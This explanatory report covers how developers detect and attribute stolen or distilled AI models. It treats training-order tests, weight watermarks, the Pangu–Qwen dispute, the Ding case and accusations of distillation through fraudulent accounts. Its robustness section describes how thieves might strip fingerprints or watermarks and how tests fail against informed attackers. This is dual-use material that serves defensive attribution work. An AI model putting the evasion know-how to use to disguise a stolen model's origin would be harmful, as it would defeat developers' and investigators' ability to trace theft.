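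Language models memorize recent training examples better than earlier ones, but the earlier ones still leave a trace. If the suspect model descends from the owner's, it should assign slightly higher probability to examples from late in the owner's training than to those from early on. An independent model should show no such trend, even if it trained on exactly the same documents, because the owner shuffled their order.

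With access to an interface, the owner takes a random sample of its training examples and finds out how probable the suspect considers each one. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the owner subtracts the score that an unrelated model gives the same text. It then calculates the correlation, ρ, between the adjusted scores and the training order. For n examples, the number of standard deviations by which the result departs from chance is roughly

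z = ρ × √n

The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. If the correlation is 0.02, reaching a p-value of 1 in 100 million requires a z-score of about 5.6, which takes about 79,000 examples. At 64 tokens (words or word fragments) each, that is about 5 million tokens. If the correlation is 0.002, the test needs 100 times as many examples.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of the open models Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. All but six had a p-value of about 1 in 100 million or lower. The method also revealed an apparent error in Pythia's documentation. A widely used version, supposedly trained on a dataset without duplicates, matched the order of the dataset with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

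The same principle can work on text alone, but with much less statistical power. One version searches the suspect text for eight-token phrases from the training data and checks whether more of them come from late in training. On text from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the typical p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and fell to 0.0003 only with 19 million, roughly the length of 150 novels. The test might help a developer estimate how much of a website its model wrote, but it can't identify the author of a few posts.

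A second version of the test needs only about a page of text but a lot of computing power. The owner makes several sister models by repeating the last part of training with the same data in new random orders, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the sisters. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and only two sisters, the median p-value was 0.0014, although the p-value was above 0.06 in a quarter of trials. If the original training run cost $1 billion, repeating the last 1 percent would cost around $10 million for each sister.

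Both versions work only if the owner kept accurate records of the training order. An outside expert would need to see at least some of those records, and developers are often reluctant to disclose their training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest revealing the order of only a harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. As with Stemma, a match wouldn't rule out distillation, since a distilled model isn't independent of the owner's training run.

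### Putting a mark in the weights

An owner can add a watermark to a model in case it is stolen. The most common text watermarks work in the software that picks each word from the model's predictions, so a thief who runs the weights with different software produces text without the watermark. A watermark has to be built into the weights to avoid this problem.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, do this for mixture-of-experts models. These contain many small networks called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. The owner uses a secret random seed to choose three experts and a "green list" containing a quarter of the model's vocabulary. It then trains the three experts to favour green tokens slightly.

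To test a suspicious text, the owner runs it through the marked model to see where those three experts would have been active. The owner then counts the green tokens that follow and compares the total with the number expected from the unmarked model. If the experts were active at 100 places and the unmarked model had a 25 percent chance of choosing a green token at each, the expected count would be 25, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 4.3. A text with 40 green tokens would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the expected count.

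te Lintelo and colleagues tried the method on eight models with 7 to 141 billion parameters. From 300 tokens of text, it detected the mark 92.5 percent of the time on average with a false-positive rate of about 1 percent. The mark lowered the models' accuracy on standard tests by only 0.4 percent, although another model found their text 14 percent less predictable by the usual measure.

When the researchers set the threshold using only text from the unmarked model, the test for one model wrongly flagged 4.7 percent of human writing, nearly five times the target. They therefore also set thresholds using human writing, text from a different model, and text from an innocent fine-tuned version of the same model, and adopted the strictest of the four.

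A developer could extend this method by giving each stored copy of its model a different seed. If stolen weights were being served through an interface, the developer would test the output against every seed, and the matching seed would identify the leaked copy. Only certain employees, offices or cloud providers would have had access to that copy.

Testing a text against more seeds raises the chance of a false match. With 50 marked copies and a 1 percent false-positive rate for each seed, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one of the 49 wrong seeds matches a given text (1 − 0.99⁴⁹). Investigators could reduce this risk by requiring a match across many long samples, since an interface can supply as much text as they want. The developer would also have to train and check 50 slightly different models, and a thief who took several copies could confuse the result. The scheme looks more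 practical for a few copies, such as those a developer gives to outside partners.

### The Pangu and Qwen dispute

On June 30, 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) lists six names, but it is uncertain who posted it. Zhang (2025), writing for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, describes an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

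Yoon and colleagues' test compares language models' attention matrices, which determine how a model relates each word to the others in a text. Every layer has four types of these matrices. For each type, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average, and plotted it as a curve from the first layer to the last. They then adjusted the curves to the same scale and calculated the correlation between those of different models.

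Pangu's four curves correlated with Qwen's at 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs in a comparison of 12 models fell between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" the smaller Qwen model, meaning that it had copied parts of Qwen to create Pangu's experts and then trained the result further. They showed that curves stayed similar in a documented case of upcycling at Alibaba.

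Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab also cited innovations in the model's architecture and said it was the first large model of its kind built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The choice of chips is irrelevant to the allegation, because a developer could continue training someone else's model on any hardware.

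Zhang also reports that the post cited a notice in Huawei's published code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. That is a plausible explanation for the notice, because developers often reuse the code that runs a model, and this doesn't require copying its weights.

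The statistical evidence is harder to judge. According to Zhang and Goldstein, the method produces a similarity score but no true p-value, so someone has to decide how high a score is suspicious. Yoon and colleagues calculated conventional p-values for their correlations, but these test whether two curves are unrelated, and independent models often have related curves. For two models with 48 layers, an unremarkable correlation of 0.5 would have a p-value of about 0.0003. If investigators instead use the counting rule from the residual test, the lowest p-value they can get from a comparison with ten other models is 1/11.

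The method performs well on known cases. It was right 99.6 percent of the time in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison on a public benchmark, just behind their own method's perfect score. The Pangu result therefore deserves serious attention, but the benchmark can't show how often two independent models would reach 0.927.

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) complain in *modelDNA* that people argued for days over the figure alone before seeing how unrelated models scored, and that no neutral party could recompute the numbers. HonestAGI's analysis also disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. Both companies had published their weights, so a trusted laboratory with a standard procedure could have checked at least the measurements.

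The public evidence shows that the two models are unusually similar on this measure and that Huawei's code contained a Qwen copyright notice, but not that Huawei started from Qwen's weights. Even if Huawei did, it would not have had to steal them, because Alibaba had made them available to download. The dispute would then be about licence terms, credit and whether Huawei had described its work honestly.

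### How many innocent models will match

Suppose a test falsely matches one in every 1,000 unrelated models, on average. A developer that runs it on 2,000 unrelated models should expect two false matches (2,000 × 0.001) and has an 86 percent chance of getting at least one. If the developer also tests one stolen copy and the test detects it, there will typically be three matches, and accusing all three companies would mean wrongly accusing two.

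At Stemma's 1 percent threshold, the same search would produce about 20 false matches. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, according to Bin Adil and Aamir. Even the better test would produce around 2,900 false matches if run on that many unrelated models.

A match is stronger evidence if investigators already suspected one company and tested only its model, because the chance of a false match is then 1 in 1,000. Investigators should therefore disclose how many models they tested, including those that didn't match.

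One way to limit false matches in a wide search is to set a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false match among 2,000 models below 5 percent, the test would have to err no more than about once in 40,000 comparisons. Such a low error rate is hard to demonstrate. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool made no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models, but a test that errs 2.8 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of the same result. Supporting a claim of a 1-in-1,000 error rate takes about 3,000 comparisons without a mistake.

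The training-order test has an advantage here because its p-values come from the owner's shuffling, not from a collection of other models. At a threshold of 1 in 100 million, a search of all 2.9 million repositories would produce about 0.03 false matches on average.

A second test can also rule out false matches, provided it isn't prone to the same errors as the first. Two behavioural tests might both wrongly match models that share training data but not ancestry. In experiments for *FNF* (2026), a widely used measure that compares models' internal activity gave high scores even to clearly unrelated models. It would be better to search with a behavioural test that is easy to run, then compare the weights of any model that matches.

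Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than failing to detect a descendant. They designed their tool to call a result inconclusive when it estimates a 50 to 90 percent probability of descent. That caution also makes sense for deterrence, because false accusations weaken it.

### Further training and deliberate removal

A thief will probably alter a stolen model, either to improve it or to hide its origin. There is encouraging evidence that tests can still identify a model after ordinary changes, but less evidence that they can do so after someone has deliberately tried to remove the traces of its origin.

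| Method | After ordinary changes | Against deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|
| Residual signature | Code Llama's score fell to 0.336, still far above unrelated models | Common disguises had no effect; in small networks, reliably hiding descent cost 12 percent of performance |
| Stemma | Caught 93.5 percent of related pairs when operators changed instructions or settings | Assumes that the operator hasn't altered the model to defeat the test |
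| Hu and colleagues' prompts | Missed mainly descendants that had lost much of their ability | Failed when the attacker knew the exact prompts; mostly worked when the attacker knew only the general method |
| Training order, with an interface | Still detectable in one OLMo model after 2.3 trillion more tokens | The clearest escapes were small models that had become much worse at predicting text |
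| Watermarking of Experts | Detected 60 to 66 percent of texts after 1,000 steps of further training | Still detected 79 to 81 percent of texts from a model distilled from the marked one |

In several of these experiments, models altered enough to escape detection lost some of their ability. That would help deterrence, since someone who steals a leading model presumably wants to keep its abilities. But the 12 percent figure was measured on tiny networks, and a well-funded thief might find a less damaging way to hide the model's origin, or restore the lost ability with more training. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that attackers have already defeated fingerprints that researchers had considered robust. Failing to find a match is therefore weak evidence that a model did not come from stolen weights.

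Experiments by Hu and colleagues also suggest that an owner can safely publish how its test works, but not the prompts it uses. The owner would have to reveal some prompts in a public trial, so it should prepare several sets.

Because the watermark survives distillation, an owner can recognise a distilled model, but marked text alone can't show whether whoever produced it has the stolen weights or only a distilled model. Telling those apart requires the suspect model's weights or other evidence, such as a record of the intrusion.

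### What a match leaves open

Even conclusive proof that a model came from stolen weights doesn't show who stole them. The company running the model may have broken into the developer's network, paid an employee for the file or downloaded it after someone else leaked it. A different mark in each copy can point investigators towards the people who had access to the stolen one, but an outsider may have used an employee's password.

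Testing also requires access to the suspect model or its output. A company that sells a chatbot must give its customers an interface, and some of them will publish what it writes. But an intelligence agency could run stolen weights on its own computers for its analysts, without releasing anything the developer could examine. If the developer hadn't noticed the original intrusion, it might never learn that a second copy existed.

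## How to find out who took or copied a model

To find out who took a model, investigators usually have to start with the developer's records, which vary with how the culprit got access. An insider uses a company account and often a company laptop, an outside intruder has to break in, and a customer who distils a model through its public interface never enters the developer's private systems.

| Suspect | Main traces | Easiest to establish | Hardest to establish |
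|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Access logs, uploads, badge and travel records | Whose account copied the files | Whom the insider meant to benefit |
| Outside intruder | Network records, malicious code, rented servers, working habits | Which machines the intruder used | The intruder's name and employer |
| Account holder | Prompts, payments, sign-up details, network addresses | Which accounts belong together | Who is using a reseller's accounts |

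### From a machine to a government

Suppose an intruder copies 2 terabytes of model weights. The storage system's access log should show which account read the file and when. Network records should show a large transfer to an unfamiliar address, which would take about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second. Investigators need to save these records quickly because companies often delete old logs. An intruder with enough access may also have altered them.

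So far the investigators have identified only an account and some machines. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, describes criminals who stole an organisation's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Anyone who relied only on the account records would have blamed the organisation whose key was stolen.

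To identify the person or group behind the machines, investigators look for features that recur across operations. Malicious code may share passages with an older tool, or two servers may have the same registration details. Operators also have habits, such as the language they write in, the hours they work and the targets they choose. Anthropic linked one espionage operation to a Russian speaker using the handle "JackPoterz". It considered the operator's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage, and added that this fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. However, the handle does not reveal the operator's real name, and other people could have similar methods and targets.

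The skill of an attack used to be another clue, because few organisations besides states could run a complex intrusion. Anthropic, which has watched attackers use its own models, says this is no longer reliable because AI lets individuals run campaigns that recently took many specialists. A very skilful theft of weights would therefore be weaker evidence that a state was responsible than it would have been a few years ago.

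Secret intelligence can fill gaps that technical evidence leaves. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that the Netherlands' intelligence service had broken into the network of the group now called Midnight Blizzard. According to the newspaper, the service also hacked a security camera near the group's office and compared visitors' faces with those of known Russian spies. Such access provides far better evidence of who employs a hacker than a snippet of code does, but a government that reveals the access will probably lose it. Governments therefore often publish their conclusion and withhold the best evidence.

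Connecting an organisation to a state takes further evidence. TechRadar's *US warns Chinese tech firms may have ties to notorious cyber espionage* describes a joint advisory in which American and allied agencies said that Chinese companies had supplied products and services to the Ministry of State Security. Supplying an intelligence ministry shows a relationship, but a company that does so can also steal for its own profit. Investigators would need evidence of an order, payment or delivery connected to the particular theft.

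Each of these steps adds doubt. Suppose investigators are 95 percent sure which group used the machines, 90 percent sure which company employs the group if they are right about that, and 70 percent sure that a government ordered the work if they are right about both. The chance that all three conclusions are correct is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 60 percent. The investigators could reasonably accuse the group while saying nothing about the government.

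### False flags and confidence levels

A false flag is evidence planted to make someone else look guilty. The Russian attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics included one in addition to the North Korean internet addresses. The attackers had copied a header, a small block of technical data, from a tool used by North Korean hackers into their malicious program. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the header listed different programming software from what was used to build the rest of the program. The mismatch was evidence that someone wanted to frame North Korea, but it didn't identify who.

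Investigators should give more weight to clues that are hard to fake. Years of consistent server rentals, payments and targets are much harder to invent than foreign words in a program, which anyone can paste in, especially if several organisations hold the records.

Confidence levels are meant to show readers how much doubt remains. American intelligence agencies follow a directive that separates the probability of a claim from the quality of the evidence for it. "Likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent, while "high", "moderate" and "low" confidence describe how good the sources and reasoning are. An agency can therefore have high confidence that something is only slightly more likely than not. Private companies use the same phrases but don't have to follow the directive, so "high confidence" may mean different things at different companies.

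### The Linwei Ding case

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how much good internal records can help a case. Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's systems between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The material covered Google's AI hardware and the software it uses to train large models in its data centres. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that prosecutors told the jury he copied documents into Apple's notes app and saved them as PDFs.

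The March 2024 indictment explains how Google found out. In early December 2023 the company noticed that Ding had uploaded more files while he was in China. Ding told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the files. About three weeks later, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads that had begun in May 2022.

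Google's logs had therefore contained evidence of the copying for about 19 months before anyone acted on it. If the files had been model weights, the logs would have helped to convict the thief, but they wouldn't have stopped anyone from using the model in the meantime.

Badge records indicated that Ding was at his office in the United States on several days in December 2023 when he was in China. Security footage showed another employee scanning his badge at the entrance. Badge records and access logs show only whose badge or password was used, so investigators need a second record to identify the person who used it.

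Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024), and later expanded the case to 14 counts. The defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the jury deliberated for three hours and convicted him on January 29, 2026, of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

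In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were connected to the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors had some evidence of a connection. Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme, and documents described plans to adapt Google's computing platform to China's needs, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

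Timing was part of the problem. The judge thought the evidence showed, at most, what Ding intended from September 2023 onward, months after he had copied most of the files. Logs can record to the second when someone copied a file, but not when that person's intent changed. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) also point to timing in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, and add that even a defendant's ineptitude can weaken proof of intent.

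On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that the fine is $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000.

### Whether anyone has stolen a leading laboratory's weights

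RAND identified two losses of model weights, and both were leaks rather than known cases of hackers breaking into a leading laboratory. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers before somebody posted it online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an old model.

The Ding case concerned technical files, and the American accusations of 2026 against Chinese AI companies concern distillation, so they don't provide such an example either. Attackers are certainly looking for AI technology. According to The Washington Times (2026), the security company CrowdStrike linked Chinese hackers to more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies. That figure covers the whole sector, so it is weak evidence of how often attackers reached model weights. A laboratory that discovered a theft of weights might also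 keep quiet to protect an investigation or its reputation.

### What customer accounts reveal about distillation

When a company distils a rival's model through a public interface, the rival holds most of the evidence. It can record every prompt, when it arrived, which account sent it and how the customer paid. Tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts look like someone collecting training data, even if each request, such as one for help with data analysis, looks ordinary on its own.

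Investigators can group such accounts by their timing, payment details and wording, but finding out who controls them is harder. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so people there turn to resellers, who pass requests through accounts opened under other identities. Lawfare reports that the resellers' customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. A suspicious payment card may therefore identify only the reseller.

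Evidence can also look stronger than it is when several clues come from the same reseller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators start out 10 percent sure that a certain laboratory controls a group of accounts. They then find a network address and a payment card, each five times as likely to appear if the laboratory is responsible. If the two clues are independent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 25:9, a probability of 74 percent. But if both belong to a reseller that the laboratory is known to use, the card may add no further evidence, and the odds would then be only 5:9, a probability of 36 percent.

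### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | How Anthropic says it identified the laboratory |
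|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata (technical details sent with each prompt) led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing fitted its public product plans |

The evidence is more direct for DeepSeek, which accounts for about 1 percent of the exchanges, than for MiniMax, which accounts for about four fifths. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. For MiniMax, one of the most striking details is that nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This does little to identify MiniMax, because many ordinary customers also follow Anthropic's releases closely.

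Anthropic said it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it only described the evidence. It didn't release the metadata, the network addresses or the names of the researchers, and it didn't explain how it had separated the laboratories' requests from those of other people using the same resellers. That separation is important because one network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests.

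Anthropic has good reasons to withhold some of this information, since customer records are private and a detailed account of the detection method would help the next distiller avoid detection. But Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it argued for export controls on chips in the same post. An independent examiner could have checked a sample of the records without publishing them.

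The post blamed the laboratories and didn't claim that the Chinese government had ordered or known about the three campaigns. It warned that foreign laboratories, including some under the Communist Party's control, could pass what they copied to military and intelligence agencies. That warning is about the danger of distillation and shouldn't count as evidence of who was behind the campaigns.

Anthropic's next major accusation was against Alibaba. In a letter seen by Reuters, it alleged that operators had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company. The exchanges average about 26 per account per day, which many ordinary users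 exceed, so an investigator would have had to notice how the accounts behaved together.

*Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges made between May and July. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At about 850 exchanges per account, that day's activity was much easier to spot. The two periods overlap, so adding their totals could count some exchanges twice.

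The letter described the operators as affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. "Affiliated" could cover an employee following instructions or a contractor who sells training data, which would imply different degrees of responsibility. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters on either occasion. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times published a defence, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). In it, Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese AI company's research institute, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian may be right that distillation is common throughout the industry, but that doesn't address who controlled the accounts.

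### A more cautious accusation from OpenAI

OpenAI was more careful about the limits of its evidence. Its report *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 30, 2026) described attempts to extract its models' reasoning, which customers don't normally see. OpenAI linked a core group of operators to Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the operators were one actor, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in July, but didn't say how many of those users it had linked to Moonshot.

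That caution was sensible. Independent security researchers had tested a related weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google early the same month, so some of the first suspicious requests could have come from people trying to help. Later bursts of thousands of requests are harder to explain that way, but using a similar technique is still not enough evidence to place two users in the same group.

Moonshot had denied in July that it created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The September disclosure made the link between Moonshot and the attempts more credible, but it didn't show that the attempts succeeded or that Moonshot trained a model on the results.

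### The government's September advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory lists which models each company targeted and which abilities it wanted. For example, the advisory accuses Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and StepFun of running its campaign through pools of employee accounts.

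These details make the accusation easier to test than earlier government statements, which gave outsiders little to check. An April White House memo said only that the government "has information indicating" large distillation campaigns, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used a similar phrase about Moonshot and Fable in July.

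But SecureWorld's long summary of the advisory mentions no account records or network logs that would let an outsider confirm who was behind the requests. Some of the advisory's evidence may also come from the companies, since it repeats the detail about MiniMax switching models within 24 hours and cites industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. Where the agencies relied on Anthropic's findings, their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They may have secret intelligence that supports the same conclusions, but readers can't check it.

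The advisory is much less definite about the Chinese state, saying the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". If the agencies were using the intelligence directive's scale, "likely" means a probability of about 55 to 80 percent that officials knew. The advisory's wording does not address whether they gave orders. SecureWorld describes the claim as an inference without direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* goes a little further, describing a practice that Beijing tacitly encouraged but did not direct.

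News reports can easily confuse where a group is based with who sponsors it. The April memo accused entities "principally based in China", but Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called them "China-backed", which implies a sponsor. If another government retaliated because of the Axios description, it could punish China for sponsorship that the memo didn't allege.

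### China's reply and the independent evidence

China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory's claims groundless and said that distillation "is a common practice", including in the United States, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. The ministry had responded similarly to the July accusation against Moonshot, denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

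The second argument deserves an answer, because AI companies routinely distil their own models and researchers distil other people's. The American complaint is mainly about false accounts and broken terms of service, so it depends on showing who opened or used the accounts. General evidence that Chinese companies favour distillation can't establish who those people were.

Reuters found good evidence that Chinese companies and universities widely use American models' answers to train domestic ones, a technique called distillation. Its journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). The documents also show that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper, which makes it easier to believe that officials knew what companies were doing. But Beijing could encourage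 a legal technique without approving fraudulent accounts, and a university paper about distillation doesn't connect Alibaba to any particular account.

The suspect model's own answers also can't show whether its developer deliberately copied another model. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A model trained on those pages could imitate OpenAI's without its developer opening an OpenAI account. DeepSeek's explanation covers only the first stage of training for one model, V3-Base, and it predates the accusations of 2026. It therefore doesn't rule out deliberate distillation at a later stage or for another model.

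The best available test would be for an examiner to search the Chinese company's training data for answers that the American developer sent to the suspicious accounts. Finding thousands of long, distinctive answers, especially ones the developer had never sent to anyone else, would be much stronger evidence than similar behaviour between the two models. It would not show whether the company collected the answers itself or bought them from a reseller. The test would also require the company's cooperation or a court order.

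When developers lack that evidence, the advisory recommends acting on suspicion. It suggests that they quietly give suspected distillers worse answers, but tell legitimate researchers about any changes. A real distiller who knew about the worse answers would move to another account. But The Next Web points out that ordinary customers who are wrongly suspected also get worse answers and have no way to know. They therefore can't offer evidence against the accusation, and the developer may never find out that it was wrong.

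## From a finding to a penalty

Identifying a culprit does them little harm until someone with power over them acts. That could be a jury, a committee of officials, a bank or a supplier, and each needs a different amount of proof. In the expected-penalty model, these decision-makers largely determine q, the chance that punishment follows once investigators know who did it.

### How much proof each penalty needs

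| Penalty in the United States | Proof needed | Speed | Reach over someone abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | Usually years | Requires an arrest, and often extradition |
| Civil suit | More likely than not | Often years, though a judge can order a temporary halt sooner | Weak if the defendant has no assets within the court's reach |
| Entity List designation | Reasonable cause to believe | No trial, but officials can wait as long as they like | Cuts a named company off from American goods worldwide |
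| Financial sanctions | An official record, which can be secret | Fast once the legal authority exists | Freezes assets in the United States and bars Americans from dealing with the target |
| Public naming | None in law | Immediate | Reaches anyone, but harms only those who depend on their reputation |

The "reasonable cause to believe" test comes from the export rules, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) restates. To meet it, officials need specific facts suggesting that a company has acted against American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which favours sanctions, calls this a relatively low threshold.

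Suppose investigators are 83 percent sure that a company diverted its chips, as in the earlier example of chips that stopped reporting. That is probably enough for a listing and might win a civil suit, but a jury should acquit. If officials listed 100 companies on evidence of that strength, about 17 would be innocent. A lower standard of proof catches more guilty companies, but Baliga and colleagues' model suggests that it deters less than it seems to, because it also raises the risk that honest companies will be penalized.

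The penalties also differ in how much evidence the authorities must disclose. A criminal defendant can see and challenge the prosecution's evidence, so prosecutors sometimes have to choose between exposing a secret source and dropping a charge. Entity listings and financial sanctions avoid this choice. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), officials base these measures on undisclosed records that often include classified intelligence. Such records withstand legal challenges well, but outsiders can't check them.

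A civil suit can produce more evidence than the victim started with. If an American developer sued a company for distilling its model, the judge could order the company to hand over its training data, which would allow the best available test of the accusation. But a defendant in China could ignore the case. The developer might then win by default, without anyone testing its evidence.

Criminal charges against people in China are similarly hard to enforce, but suspects do travel. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, mentions an alleged Chinese state hacker who was arrested on holiday in Milan and extradited to the United States. An indictment can therefore confine someone to countries that won't hand them over. That is a serious penalty for a broker with customers abroad but a minor one for an intelligence officer who seldom leaves China.

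### Who decides on an Entity List designation

A committee of officials from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on the Entity List. It adds a company by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). When all five departments take part, three votes are enough to list a company, and any one department can block its removal. A company listed by mistake may therefore have trouble getting off the list.

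After the vote, Commerce still has to publish the decision. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained why Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China, was still not on the list by saying that "Commerce has the pen". Four agencies had wanted it listed for months, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). RedState is a conservative news site, and Bessent was deflecting blame from the Treasury, but there is other evidence that Commerce has held back decisions.

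### Megaspeed from 2024 to 2026

Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. These dates come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, covered in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs had begun their own inquiry into possible false declarations about servers.

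Nvidia was the first to impose a penalty. Servers often sat in boxes at Megaspeed's data centres for weeks or months before installation, and Nvidia's staff began to suspect that Megaspeed didn't want them to look in every box. In June 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a "no-sale" list, according to Huang's testimony, reported in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. A supplier can act this quickly because it doesn't have to prove anything. Who at Nvidia was responsible for such decisions is less clear. Lawmakers said that Huang described Teter as in charge of export compliance, but that Teter told them he wasn't.

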